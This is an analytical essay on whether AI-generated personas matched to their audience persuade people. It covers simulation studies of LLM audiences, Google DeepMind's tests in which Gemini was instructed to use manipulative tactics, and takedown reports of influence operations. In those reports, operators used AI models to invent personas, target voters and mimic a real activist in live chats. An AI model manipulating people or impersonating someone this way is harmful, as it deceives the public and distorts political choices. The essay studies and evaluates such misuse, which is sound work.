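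The same problem affects *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), in which a debater's assigned age, sex, culture and class affected how well it persuaded other models. Personas aged 40 did worse than those aged 20 or 60, and libertarian-left personas did best. These are general advantages of a speaker, not effects of matching the speaker to the listener. They may not even be general advantages. Jang and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated partisan debaters drifted towards the underlying model's own position, so a libertarian-left persona might do well by arguing for what the listening model was already inclined to say.

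### Do they change their minds as people do?

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison with real individuals in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic, and asked again. Six language models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographics, personality and starting view.

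When given participants' real starting views, five of the six models showed no significant overall lean in either direction. Their guesses about individuals were still off by 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale, and some of their success came easily because many participants hadn't changed their minds. When the models had to guess the starting views from personal details, all six failed to reproduce the final views. Pohl and colleagues tried leaving out demographics and personality in three models, and this made no consistent difference to accuracy.

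Pohl and colleagues found that the models' rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no correlation with the participants' own (between −0.04 and 0.02). Demographics barely predicted which participants changed their minds, but ethnicity and qualifications did predict the changes that GPT-5.2 simulated. The researchers used a loose screening test for these demographic effects, so the pattern may be partly noise. If it is real, a simulation could show demographic effects that the audience doesn't have.

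Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from r/changemyview, the forum used in the Zurich experiment. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were right between 54 and 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

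The models erred systematically, giving more weight than people did to signs of credibility, such as personal experience or professional expertise, and less to emotional appeals. Carol's thirty years of driving a bus would probably look more useful in a simulated test than it is. Replies that used "we" and "our" were less likely to convince the models, but these words made no reliable difference to real posters, so a simulation could also make useful or harmless wording look like a mistake. Because the bias runs in both directions, a researcher can't correct for it by shrinking every simulated effect by the same amount.

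The result also depends on how a researcher describes the listener. In *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) created 1,000 simulated listeners whose opinions come from particular experiences. In their example, two people both find camping exhausting. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent would address only the first objection, and a persuader couldn't tell from a person's age or gender which objection they have.

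A DeepSeek model making simple, unplanned appeals persuaded about 20 per cent of these listeners when DeepSeek also played them, 25 per cent when GPT-5 nano did and 5 per cent when a Qwen model did. On an older test with less detailed listeners and a different standard for success, the corresponding figures were 80, 65 and 72 per cent. The detailed listeners stuck more closely to their backgrounds, but that doesn't show that their lower rates are closer to those of real people.

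Pictures add a further difficulty. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (Tsai and Lai, 2026) repeated six marketing experiments on logos and images with simulated consumers, each assigned an age, gender and location. The models recognised the visual features correctly, but no set-up reproduced more than two of the six human effects. One model found a product with an angular logo more comfortable than the same product with a round one, whereas people had felt the opposite. Even when the models were given evidence from the original studies, their answers varied less than half as much as people's, and varying the consumers' demographics didn't restore the spread. A model may well see that Carol's photograph shows a woman of about 60 without reacting to it as a woman of 60 would.

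### What a simulated match effect can show

Simulation may be a sensible first check for a campaign that wants to know whether a message about property tax will do better on average than one about batteries. Tsai and Lai cite a study in which a language model predicted the results of 70 survey experiments about as accurately as pooled human forecasters. Harry and Feng describe simulated people built from two-hour interviews, which predicted the interviewees' survey answers 83 per cent as accurately as the interviewees reproduced their own answers when asked again.

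A match effect is harder to simulate because it depends on an interaction between the listener and the speaker. Harry and Feng tested simulations on a similar problem, using a survey about advertisements for a clinical trial. In the real survey, the best theme depended on how much the person trusted the healthcare system. Their simulation, which let the situation determine which of a person's identities was active, reproduced the general effect of trust on ratings but not the finding that different themes suited different people. They also offer a proof, under two assumptions, that a simulation with fixed profiles can't capture the part of a response that is specific to a person in a situation, however detailed the profiles are. The failure of their own simulation suggests that dropping fixed profiles isn't enough.

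Language models' training data also includes a great deal of text about how people trust those who resemble them, so a simulated listener that responds better to a similar speaker may only be repeating this common belief. Roy treats the small rise with similarity as a check that the simulation works, but a simulation that reproduced the canvassing experiments, in which a shared race made no detectable difference, would have shown no rise.

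Simulated audiences can still help researchers find arguments they hadn't thought of, a use that Jang and colleagues recommend. Researchers can also use them to test whether a scoring method works before paying participants, and to see how one model responds when another adopts an identity. Those responses matter in their own right if AI agents increasingly read messages for people. These uses don't provide an estimate of how much Carol's age adds to persuasion among pensioners.

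### How developers test for manipulation

Some AI developers test, before or after release, whether their models can manipulate people. Google DeepMind has described its method in detail in nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, which tested its model Gemini 3 Pro on real participants. The researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, in contrast to persuasion by facts and sound arguments.

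Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. About a third read information cards. The others talked with Gemini, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics to pursue the goal with half of these participants, and not to deceive or invent facts with the other half. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition, donate or invest part of their bonus, or give up some of it for a trial of a supplement.

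On policy, both versions of Gemini changed beliefs more than the cards did, and the manipulative version was not significantly better than the other. On investments, the manipulative version was significantly better than the other at strengthening people's existing views. On supplements, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to results in another.

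These studies don't vary the speaker's identity. In the investment and health studies, the researchers told participants they were trying out an AI platform, so no persona posed as a neighbour of their age. The researchers compared the AI with cards, not with a human persuader. They also counted how often the model used eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and pressure to conform, but using a false identity wasn't one of them. Yet they class deception as manipulation, so by their definition Carol's false identity would manipulate her readers even if everything she wrote about the bond were true.

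Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated participants, and Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in these than with real people. They think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. Simulation can therefore distort measurements of the model's behaviour as well as the audience's.

The results feed into a formal safety rule. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets out when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the non-AI comparison,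 but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and that it stayed below the alert level. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory and said it covered direct interactions between people and AI. That wording fits a chatbot better than a model that writes posts for Carol, whose readers don't know they are dealing with AI.

Other organisations use different tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous abilities the company assesses, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI's assessment of o1 relied mainly on ratings. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, led the large British experiments on personal data. These varied what the model knew about the listener, but not the identity the model claimed.

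A developer could test the effect of a speaker's identity in a study like Google DeepMind's without recruiting more people. About 6,700 of its participants talked to Gemini. If half had talked to a persona resembling them and half to a mismatched one, the study could have reliably detected a match effect as small as about 0.07 SD, pooling all topics and countries. Using personas would involve deception, but the study already deceived participants by inventing the charities, funds and supplements. The researchers explained this afterwards with a video and a compulsory quiz.

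## What reports on dismantled influence operations show

Developers' tests for manipulation leave out the speaker's identity, but people who run covert campaigns have to choose one for each account. They have posed as students in San Diego, nurses in Africa and freelance writers in the United States. The public learns about these campaigns mainly from takedown reports, in which whoever removed or exposed a network describes who ran it, what it posted and how far it spread. The reports are good evidence of the kinds of personas operators build and fair evidence of the audiences they reach, but they contain very little about whether anyone's opinion changed.

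### Who writes the reports and what they can see

Social media companies can see the accounts that influence operations use on their platforms. Investigators at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can tell which accounts work together, what the operators spent on advertising and how many accounts follow them. Meta reports in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that it has found networks targeting at least 135 countries since it began reporting, and has traced 53 of the networks to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China. In CSET's *Old meets new in online influence*, the Georgetown University researcher Josh Goldstein calls the attributions in Meta's reports some of the strongest in the field. Meta used to publish the reports quarterly and now does so twice a year.

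AI companies see the prompts, and an operator may ask a model to plan a campaign, invent the biographies and write the posts. Anthropic can therefore sometimes stop an operation before it publishes anything, but once the material leaves Claude, the company depends on public sources and other companies to learn what became of it. Any one developer may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that operators increasingly seemed to use several AI models.

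Outside investigators mostly work from what anyone can see online. Fortune (2024) reported that before the 2024 US election, Graphika, a New York firm that tracks online networks, traced an account posing as American to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese state operation. Prosecutors can also get warrants to search accounts, and their affidavits can name the agency behind a network. Neither investigators nor prosecutors routinely ask the people who saw the posts what they thought of them.

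### The Breakout Scale

In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) proposed six categories for comparing operations without knowing whether they changed anyone's mind. Measuring opinion properly would take polls before, during and after a campaign, and investigators seldom find a campaign at its start. But they can see whether its content spreads from the community where the operator planted it to others.

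| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | A Polish network that posted 15,000 tweets in a few minutes in 2017 and fell silent within hours |
| Two | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any | Spamouflage in 2020, when only its own accounts reacted to its posts |
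| Three | It spreads through several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream media covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it | An Iranian network's false story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | WikiLeaks' offer to publish emails that Russian military intelligence had stolen from US Democrats in 2016 |
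| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The resignation of the Democratic Party's chair after the emails came out |

An operation can move up the scale and back down. A high category doesn't prove influence, since a politician may repeat a claim in order to reject it.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, argues that the scale works for campaigns that want to go viral but less well for those that do not. Carol Brandt, who won her fifty votes inside one Facebook group, did not need to go viral. If nobody repeated her post elsewhere, she would be in Category One, alongside networks that reached no one. If a newspaper then quoted her in an article that changed no votes, she could rise to Category Four.

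This seriously limits what the ratings can show about demographic matching. An operator who fits a persona closely to one group may want the message to stay in that group, so limited spread may be intentional. A rating of One or Two is good evidence that an operation didn't spread, but weak evidence that its personas failed to persuade the people who saw them.

### Personas and audiences on Facebook and Instagram

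In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had stopped five operations that used its models, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. STOIC, a commercial firm whose network of fake accounts also appears in Meta's takedown reports, ran the Israeli one. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel* reports that the campaigns reached few people, and Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none rated higher than Category Two.

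By August 2026, influence operations routinely used AI. Every network in Meta's report for the second half of that year used some form of generative AI that the company could identify. The table shows six of these networks, starting with those that relied most on invented people. Meta's follower counts include every account that follows at least one of a network's Pages or Instagram accounts.

| Origin and audience | Who the accounts claimed to be | Facebook Page followers | Instagram followers |
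|---|---|---|---|
| Iran to the United States | Students, activists and graphic designers in named American cities | none reported | 79,400 |
| Iran to Nigeria, South Africa and three other African countries | Nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates | 12,800 | 4,200 |
| Russia to Western countries, mainly France | Analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees | 200 | 200 |
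| Russia to Armenia and Armenians abroad | Local media brands and young Armenians | 9,600 | 10,400 |
| Israel, for paying clients, to eight countries | Local news sources, religious organisations and political activists | 32,500 | 248,000 |
| France and Spain, probably for Russians, to France and seven African countries | Pages with local names and fake administrators | 184,200 | 5,400 |

The two networks with the largest audiences mostly ran pages and brands that looked local, while the Russian network with the most elaborate personas had the smallest audience. Meta calls these "full-stack synthetic personas" because AI generated the photographs, the biographies and videos of the same invented people talking to the camera. That network spent about $6,400 on advertising and had at most 400 followers, which is at least $16 per follower. The network run from France and Spain spent about $21,400,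 or roughly 11 cents per follower. It first attracted people with patriotic advertisements and later put political posts into their feeds.

The figures show that a realistic persona is not enough to draw an audience. They don't establish that pages work better than personas, because the two networks addressed different countries on different subjects, and advertising buys other things besides followers.

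Follower counts can also mislead because some followers may be fake accounts. The Israeli network used clusters of automated accounts to post AI-generated comments on its main pages, a tactic its operators called "Mother-Child". Meta removed 1,044 of the network's Instagram accounts, which is less than half a per cent of the 248,000 followers. Most of those followers therefore can't have been the network's own accounts, but they could have been bought from somebody else.

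Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that the 79,400 accounts following the Iranian network aimed at Americans followed its meme pages, which the supposed students and designers managed. Many of these followers may never have looked at who ran the pages. The operators also used the personas to propose joint posts to prominent politicians and news outlets, but none of those attempts succeeded. Meta described the operation's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited", which is still better than most state-backed campaigns achieve.

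The persona most like Carol is "Ani", a supposed 25-year-old who divides her time between Berlin and Yerevan. Her Instagram biography, in German, promised honest and blunt opinions about Armenia. The Russian network behind her wanted to help a party in Armenia's June 2026 election, and part of its audience was the Armenian diaspora in Germany. She matched those readers in origin and place, and presumably in style. Meta thinks AI probably generated her. It gives follower totals only for the whole network, so we can't tell how many people followed Ani or whether she had more followers than the network's media brands.

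### Ordinary citizens, in bulk

Other operators have put more effort into the number of personas than into each one. In July 2024 the US Justice Department (2024) announced that it had searched 968 accounts on X and seized two internet domains. According to its affidavits, staff at the Russian state broadcaster RT developed an AI system that invented the profiles, often of people supposedly living in the United States, and Russia's Federal Security Service operated them. X then suspended the remaining accounts. The number of accounts does not show how many Americans read them.

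The first influence case Anthropic published, in 2025, was a commercial service that managed more than 100 personas. Its September 2026 report includes larger cases. In one, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, used Claude to build a platform for influencing Malaysian politics and sold access to it. The platform combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records, and sorted people in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive divisions. It also controlled about 1,000 fake X accounts and a false news site, Malaysia Pulse.

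This is one of the most detailed attempts at demographic targeting in any takedown report, but the targeting and the accounts seem to have had different purposes. Anthropic reports that the company had optimised the accounts to inflate views and likes. Spread evenly over the constituencies, 1,000 accounts would come to fewer than five each, too few to provide a fake neighbour for every local group. The seller's own dashboard recorded engagement in the millions for one official, but Anthropic couldn't verify those figures. It found no sign that the content had spread to real communities, and rated the operation Category Two.

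The French advertising agency with about 70 false news sites received the same rating. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the articles, many of them with AI-generated photographs. The agency tailored the message heavily, having Claude rewrite one story in opposite political directions for different audiences and add a political angle to stories that had none. The sites' writers were invented, and so were some of the followers of the network's X accounts. In the first weeks, most of these fake followers had ties to the Democratic Republic of Congo, the subject of 318 of the network's articles.

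Anthropic put a third network, in Kenya, in Category One. Its operator ordered tweets in batches of 50, written to sound like ordinary people speaking spontaneously. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same template to advertise shops. The posts never spread beyond the network's own fake accounts and some local influencers.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a team, probably at a private company with government clients, that posed as Chinese immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors in the United States. The team used these personas to encourage a former Chinese police officer, who now makes YouTube videos in America, to criticise the United States. Because many personas addressed him, he might well have concluded that his audience wanted such videos.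 A planning document the team uploaded recommended "real, trustworthy and daily life personas" for Facebook. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement, and it rated the activity Category One, though that rating is a poor measure of an attempt to sway one man.

### Accounts run by agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks, such as opening an account and posting from it, without a person directing each step. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a republished New York Times investigation, found that operators in Iran, China and Israel used agents for every stage of a campaign, from creating the accounts to coordinating their posts. The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download, so no AI company could cut them off. US officials and security researchers called the campaigns crude.

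The Iranian campaign in the article looks like the one that Meta removed. Its accounts posed as everyday Americans in big cities, tagged journalists and politicians, posted memes and had nearly 80,000 followers. Meta's description of the network it removed mentions AI-made content but not autonomous agents, so the evidence for the agents' role is what the officials and researchers told the newspaper. Agents that open accounts and coordinate posts are also less autonomous than the self-directing swarms that Schroeder and colleagues call speculative.

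One of the Israeli campaigns came from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose agents commented on posts about Israel's coming election, both for and against the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. A US security official spoke of thousands of accounts. In a Jerusalem Post article on the same investigation, IntelEye's co-founder Maor Sellek says the company bought 10,000 accounts but only about 1,000 worked. The comments were meant to raise engagement, and he says they were not very successful. Sellek also says the work was defensive research and that IntelEye doesn't run influence campaigns, so he has a reason to play down its effect.

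It is hard to see why an operation trying to win votes would argue both sides. It may be running a test, or building accounts that each camp would accept as its own. AI agents make it easy to maintain a persona for every camp, but that doesn't make a persona more useful if nobody replies to it.

### Experts, journalists and a real acquaintance

Some invented identities are designed to convey authority. Elaborate Russian-run personas on Instagram supposedly worked for the "International Burke Institute", a purported think tank in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty". OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One country report referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light instead of the German *Ampel*.

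This operation shows that a single company may see only part of an operation's audience. Meta, acting on information from OpenAI, saw about 200 followers on each of its two platforms. OpenAI found Telegram channels linked to the same operators with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three. Those channels posed as news outlets or had names such as "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), so the larger audience again belonged to a channel rather than an invented person.

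Iranian operators aimed their personas at editors in a campaign that OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) calls "Bogus Bylines". According to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the campaign used seven invented Western journalists, and about a dozen small and medium outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of their articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One of the seven, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer, but location labels visible on X and Instagram contradicted this.

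Hoskins's supposed American nationality helped him get articles published, an effect that most experiments on matching don't test. He had to convince only one editor at a time, and readers then saw the article in an outlet they already knew. Like Carol's membership of the Facebook group, his nationality gave him access to an audience. It may also have helped persuade readers, since few would expect an American to side with Iran. OpenAI's evidence shows that the articles appeared, but not how many people read them or what they thought of the author.

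The October report's other case, "Dark Clark", is the highest-rated operation OpenAI has disrupted. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says it was the company's first in Category Five, which by Nimmo's definition means that prominent people amplified its content. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026) reports that OpenAI also considered it the most complex it had seen. Russian operators used an invented woman, "Mia Clark", to control the Social Research Center. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It hired real people there, who apparently did their research in good faith, while the operators worked to damage Ukraine's reputation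 and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

The center's staff in this operation were real Latin Americans, and they seem to have written much of what it published themselves, without AI. The only synthetic persona was the woman who gave them orders, and the staff were her audience. The operators also forged documents and presented them as leaks, which may have attracted more attention than anyone's identity did. Much of what OpenAI learned came from the operators' reports to a superior, in which they claimed successes with the press. They had reason to exaggerate, so those claims need outside confirmation.

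The closest imitation in these reports was of a real person the audience already knew. Anthropic found that people linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, learn his writing style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI. The operators also sorted people inside Iran by age, city, occupation, politics and arrest history, and made animated avatars that looked like average Iranians.

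Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because its material spread mainly through the group's own media. The rating reflects the broadcasts and Instagram accounts, but it can't measure how messages affected people who believed they were from a friend, a much closer connection than someone in the same age bracket. There is no figure for how many of those conversations changed someone's mind.

In the operation that Anthropic rated highest, by contrast, a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, had Claude write pro-Russian items in the style of a local journalist. A radio station broadcast them every day, which put the operation in Category Four. The local voice may have made the items more believable, but the station supplied the listeners. Across its nine cases, Anthropic found the widest real audiences where state media distributed the content.

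### Do personas fail, or do only the failures get caught?

On one reading of these cases, tailored personas mostly fail to find an audience. All five operations that OpenAI reported in 2024 stayed in the two lowest categories, as did four of the eight that Anthropic rated in 2026. Some failed despite having plenty of time and money. The Burke Institute registered its website about 18 months before OpenAI and Meta exposed it, but its personas still had only a few hundred followers on Meta's platforms. Operations that rely little on personas can fail too. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, puts little effort into identities and relies on the volume of its advertisements. It builds no audience, and Meta usually blocks the advertisements before anyone sees them.

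Alternatively, investigators may mainly see the operations that were clumsy or caught early. The sites in the French agency's report published near-identical articles within three minutes of each other, and the Burke Institute left Russian words in its German political content. An operator who avoided such mistakes would be harder to find. In GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Goldstein warned against reading too much into OpenAI's first report in 2024. One alleged operation became public only through a leak. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes internal documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, had mined social media profiles and created synthetic personas to influence people in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

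The Zurich experiment on Reddit gives an unusual look at what goes unreported, because its operators eventually admitted to it. Reddit had probably removed most of the known accounts by then but had not publicly reported an operation. A platform can therefore remove many of an operation's accounts without recognising the operation, or without announcing it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 operations find a large audience. If investigators catch half of the 80 failures but only a tenth of the successes, their reports will describe 40 failures and 2 successes, and the success rate will look like about one in twenty instead of one in five. The bias could also run the other way, since investigators are more likely to notice a campaign that millions of people see. If they catch a fifth of the failures and 60 per cent of the successes, their reports will describe 16 failures and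 12 successes, and personas will look about twice as effective as they are.

Both kinds of bias seem to be present. Anthropic learned of the Central African operation, the most widely heard of those it reported, from outside investigators who were already following it. It found several others through its own monitoring of Claude, which doesn't depend on whether anybody reads the output. The choice of what to publish adds another filter, since Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. Nobody can work out the true success rate from the reports without knowing how likely each kind of operation is to be caught.

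Early removal also makes it hard to judge how many people the personas could have reached. If a network's audience doubles every two months, it will be sixteen times as large after a year as after four months, so even an accurate count at removal in the fourth month would badly understate its potential reach. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) examines in detail an Iranian operation that the company caught early, and Anthropic stopped several of the operations it reported before they could build an audience. The numbers in those reports are small partly because the companies acted quickly.

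Selection doesn't undermine every conclusion. The Burke Institute's failure shows that a realistic face, a biography and an advertising budget don't guarantee an audience, and one case in Category Five shows that an operation with an invented leader can reach prominent people. But the reports can't show how often either happens.

### The comparison nobody has published

None of these reports compares personas that match their audience with personas that do not. Comparing networks is a poor substitute, because they differ in country, subject, budget, age and luck. For example, Ani's operators and the Burke Institute's both worked for Russian interests, and one network had about fifty times as many followers as the other. But one was campaigning in an election that its readers cared about, while the other was promoting an index of sovereignty.

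Platforms may already have better data. Meta describes a network, run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, in which a cluster of accounts posted identical text within a very short time. Munger did something similar on purpose when he sent the same rebuke from accounts that showed white or Black cartoon men. Meta knows a good deal about its readers, so if the accounts in its network differed in apparent age or nationality, it could check whether readers responded more to the ones that resembled them. It could also exclude responses from other fake accounts, which outsiders can't do reliably.

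If 2 per cent of people responded to a post from a mismatched persona and 2.2 per cent to one from a matched persona, such a comparison would need about 160,000 views by different people, split equally between the two personas, to detect the difference reliably. A network with 400 followers could never supply that many, though one with 248,000 might. The result would still share the main flaw of the advertising tests on Meta, which is that the platform's own system chooses who sees each post.

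Operators have occasionally tried to measure opinion. One Russian network that Meta removed promoted favourable articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, to Americans while surveying whether they viewed him positively. The surveys often used leading questions, and the network advertised the answers as if they were ordinary statistics. Even honest surveys would have shown only whether opinion of Dmitriev changed during the campaign, not whether the accounts' identities contributed to any change.

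## Who engaged with exposed personas, and whether opinions moved

Meta has not published how readers responded to different kinds of personas, but in October 2018 Twitter released data that allow a similar comparison. The data came from fake American accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company funded by the Russian government. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) reports that the agency's staff worked 12-hour shifts and that more than 80 of them were on its English-language operation in July 2016. Some posed as liberals and attacked Hillary Clinton, while others posed as conservatives, Black activists, local newspapers or players of word games.

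For each tweet, the release shows how many likes, retweets and replies it had received by the time Twitter suspended the account. The public version hid the names of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, but researchers could apply for a version with all the names. One employer ran every persona on one platform in roughly the same years, so differences in country and budget matter much less than in comparisons of separate networks.

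### Engagement by claimed identity

Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues (2022), in *Black trolls matter*, obtained the accounts' full names and analysed 5.2 million tweets, excluding the agency's retweets of other people's posts. They started with an existing scheme that sorted the accounts into types, such as right-wing, left-wing and fake news outlet. Three coders then reviewed the profile and five random tweets of each of the 218 left-wing accounts, and moved the 107 whose personas were Black into a separate category.

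| Claimed identity | Accounts | Likes, retweets and replies | Average per tweet (conservative = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 400 | 25.0 million | 1 |
| Black activist | 107 | 22.7 million | about 2.4 |
| Other left-wing | 111 | 4.6 million | about 1.4 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the totals and the relative number of tweets. About three-quarters of the tweets from Black-presenting accounts received at least one like. The share was about a third or less in every other category.

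These averages could differ because some accounts had more followers or posted more pictures, so Freelon and colleagues fitted a negative binomial model, a kind of regression for counts that are mostly zero and occasionally enormous. In simplified form,

log(expected reactions) = a + b(claimed identity) + c(controls)

The model controlled for the tweet's age, its length, its numbers of hashtags, links and mentions, and whether it contained an image or a video. It also controlled for the account's age and its numbers of followers and accounts followed. The full data set was too large and lopsided for the model to produce stable estimates, so the researchers drew 500 tweets at random from each of nine account types, fitted the model, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results.

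Because the model works with logarithms, the exponential of the difference between two identities' coefficients gives the ratio of their predicted engagement. For retweets, the coefficients were 2.864 for Black activist accounts and 2.102 for other left-wing accounts, a difference of 0.762, so the model predicts about 2.1 times as many retweets for the Black activist accounts.

| Reaction | Black activist compared with other left-wing | Black activist compared with conservative |
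|---|---|---|
| Retweets | 2.1 times as many | 3.0 times as many |
| Likes | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |
| Replies | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

Posing as a Black activist had the highest coefficient of any identity for all three reactions, and Freelon and colleagues call it the most effective predictor of engagement "by far". But two other identities came fairly close on retweets, and the advantage in replies was small. Some of the controls also mattered more than the choice of identity. Attaching a video multiplied expected retweets by about 8, and attaching an image by about 5.

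The statistical uncertainty is larger than it looks. For retweets, the interval around the Black activist coefficient runs only from 2.818 to 2.911, but it seems to describe how precisely the 1,000 repetitions estimated their own average, so more repetitions would narrow it without adding any data. The operation had only 107 Black-presenting accounts, and tweets from the same account tend to succeed or fail together. If a few talented writers happened to run those accounts, their skill would appear in the model as an effect of the identity, much as a few persuasive doctors could have produced an apparent effect of race in the Oakland experiment.

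### Who replied to whom

High engagement with Black-presenting accounts doesn't show that Black readers were responding. Freelon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on the race of the people who liked or retweeted the posts.

Freelon and Lokot (2020), in *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum*, come closer to identifying the audience. They collected 2.06 million replies to the agency's accounts and used an algorithm to group users who mostly replied to the same accounts. Four of the ten largest groups, with 47.5 per cent of the users, replied mainly to conservative personas. Another 16.5 per cent of users replied mostly to left-wing personas and 14 per cent to Black-presenting ones. @ten_gop, which posed as Tennessee Republicans, drew 85.5 per cent of the replies in one of the conservative groups, and @crystal1johnson drew a third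 of the replies in the group that engaged mostly with Black-presenting personas.

Freelon and Lokot then estimated the politics of 500 people from each group by looking at which public figures they followed. On average, people who answered conservative personas were right of centre, and people who answered left-wing or Black-presenting personas were left of centre. So the personas were mostly talking to people who shared their professed politics. However, the researchers had to exclude about a quarter of the sampled people, who followed none of the figures on their list, and the averages don't rule out a minority who replied to argue.

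The essay also reports that users engaged mainly with accounts that shared their ideological "and/or racial" identities, but the measurements cover only ideology. The group labelled "Black" consists of people who replied to Black-presenting accounts, and many of those people may have been white progressives. Even the political match is weak evidence that similarity helps a persona, because people mostly follow accounts they agree with and seldom see others. Carol Brandt would likewise get most of her replies from people in her own Facebook group, whether or not her age, 61, mattered to them.

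### Other explanations for the engagement

The most serious rival explanation is the subject of the posts. Nearly all the leading tweets in the Black-presenting group were about race, either denouncing police violence or celebrating achievements such as a schoolboy's victory in a Texas spelling bee. The regression doesn't control for topic, so it can't distinguish readers who responded to the apparent author from readers who cared about the subject.

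The agency also copied much of its best material from others. Nextgov's *Foreign-Influence Operation* (2018), an article on two reports for the Senate Intelligence Committee, describes a Facebook page whose repost of a police brutality video received more than half a million shares. In one of the reports, the agency's most-liked Instagram post was an image made by a Black-owned leather goods company. Readers might have shared both just as often from any other source.

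The model only partly controls for timing, because it treats the effect of a tweet's age as a steady trend and can't capture a week when one police shooting dominates the news. Posting volume may matter too, since Black-presenting accounts tweeted about three times as much per account as the other left-wing accounts, and regular posting can build a loyal audience. The model includes the number of hashtags but not which ones, and a popular hashtag can put a tweet in front of many more people.

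If some accounts had more followers for unrelated reasons, such as an early start, controlling for follower count makes the comparison fairer. But if people followed an account because it seemed to belong to a Black activist, the control removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. The potential audiences also differed in size, since Black Americans were overrepresented on Twitter.

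Amplification by the agency's own accounts is a less convincing explanation. Freelon and colleagues counted how many retweets and replies came from other accounts on Twitter's list. For Black-presenting, left-wing and conservative personas, about 0.2 per cent or less did, compared with 73 per cent of retweets for accounts that spread invented disasters and other false stories. The count doesn't cover likes, for which Twitter released no comparable data, or fake accounts run by anyone else. Still, bought retweets could explain a threefold difference only if they had heavily favoured the Black-presenting accounts.

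A better test would compare similar posts that the agency published under different identities, so that the topic and material stayed the same. The millions of tweets in the release might include some.

### When X revealed where accounts were based

In November 2025, X (formerly Twitter) began showing on each profile the country or region from which the account seemed to operate. The labels immediately contradicted many accounts that presented themselves as American. If readers had engaged with these accounts partly because they seemed to be fellow Americans, engagement should have fallen.

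Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, followed 8,200 politically interested accounts that claimed to be in the United States. A new X feature showed a different location for half of them. The researchers measured how that half changed between the seven weeks before the feature and the fourteen weeks after it, and subtracted the change among the accounts whose claims were true.

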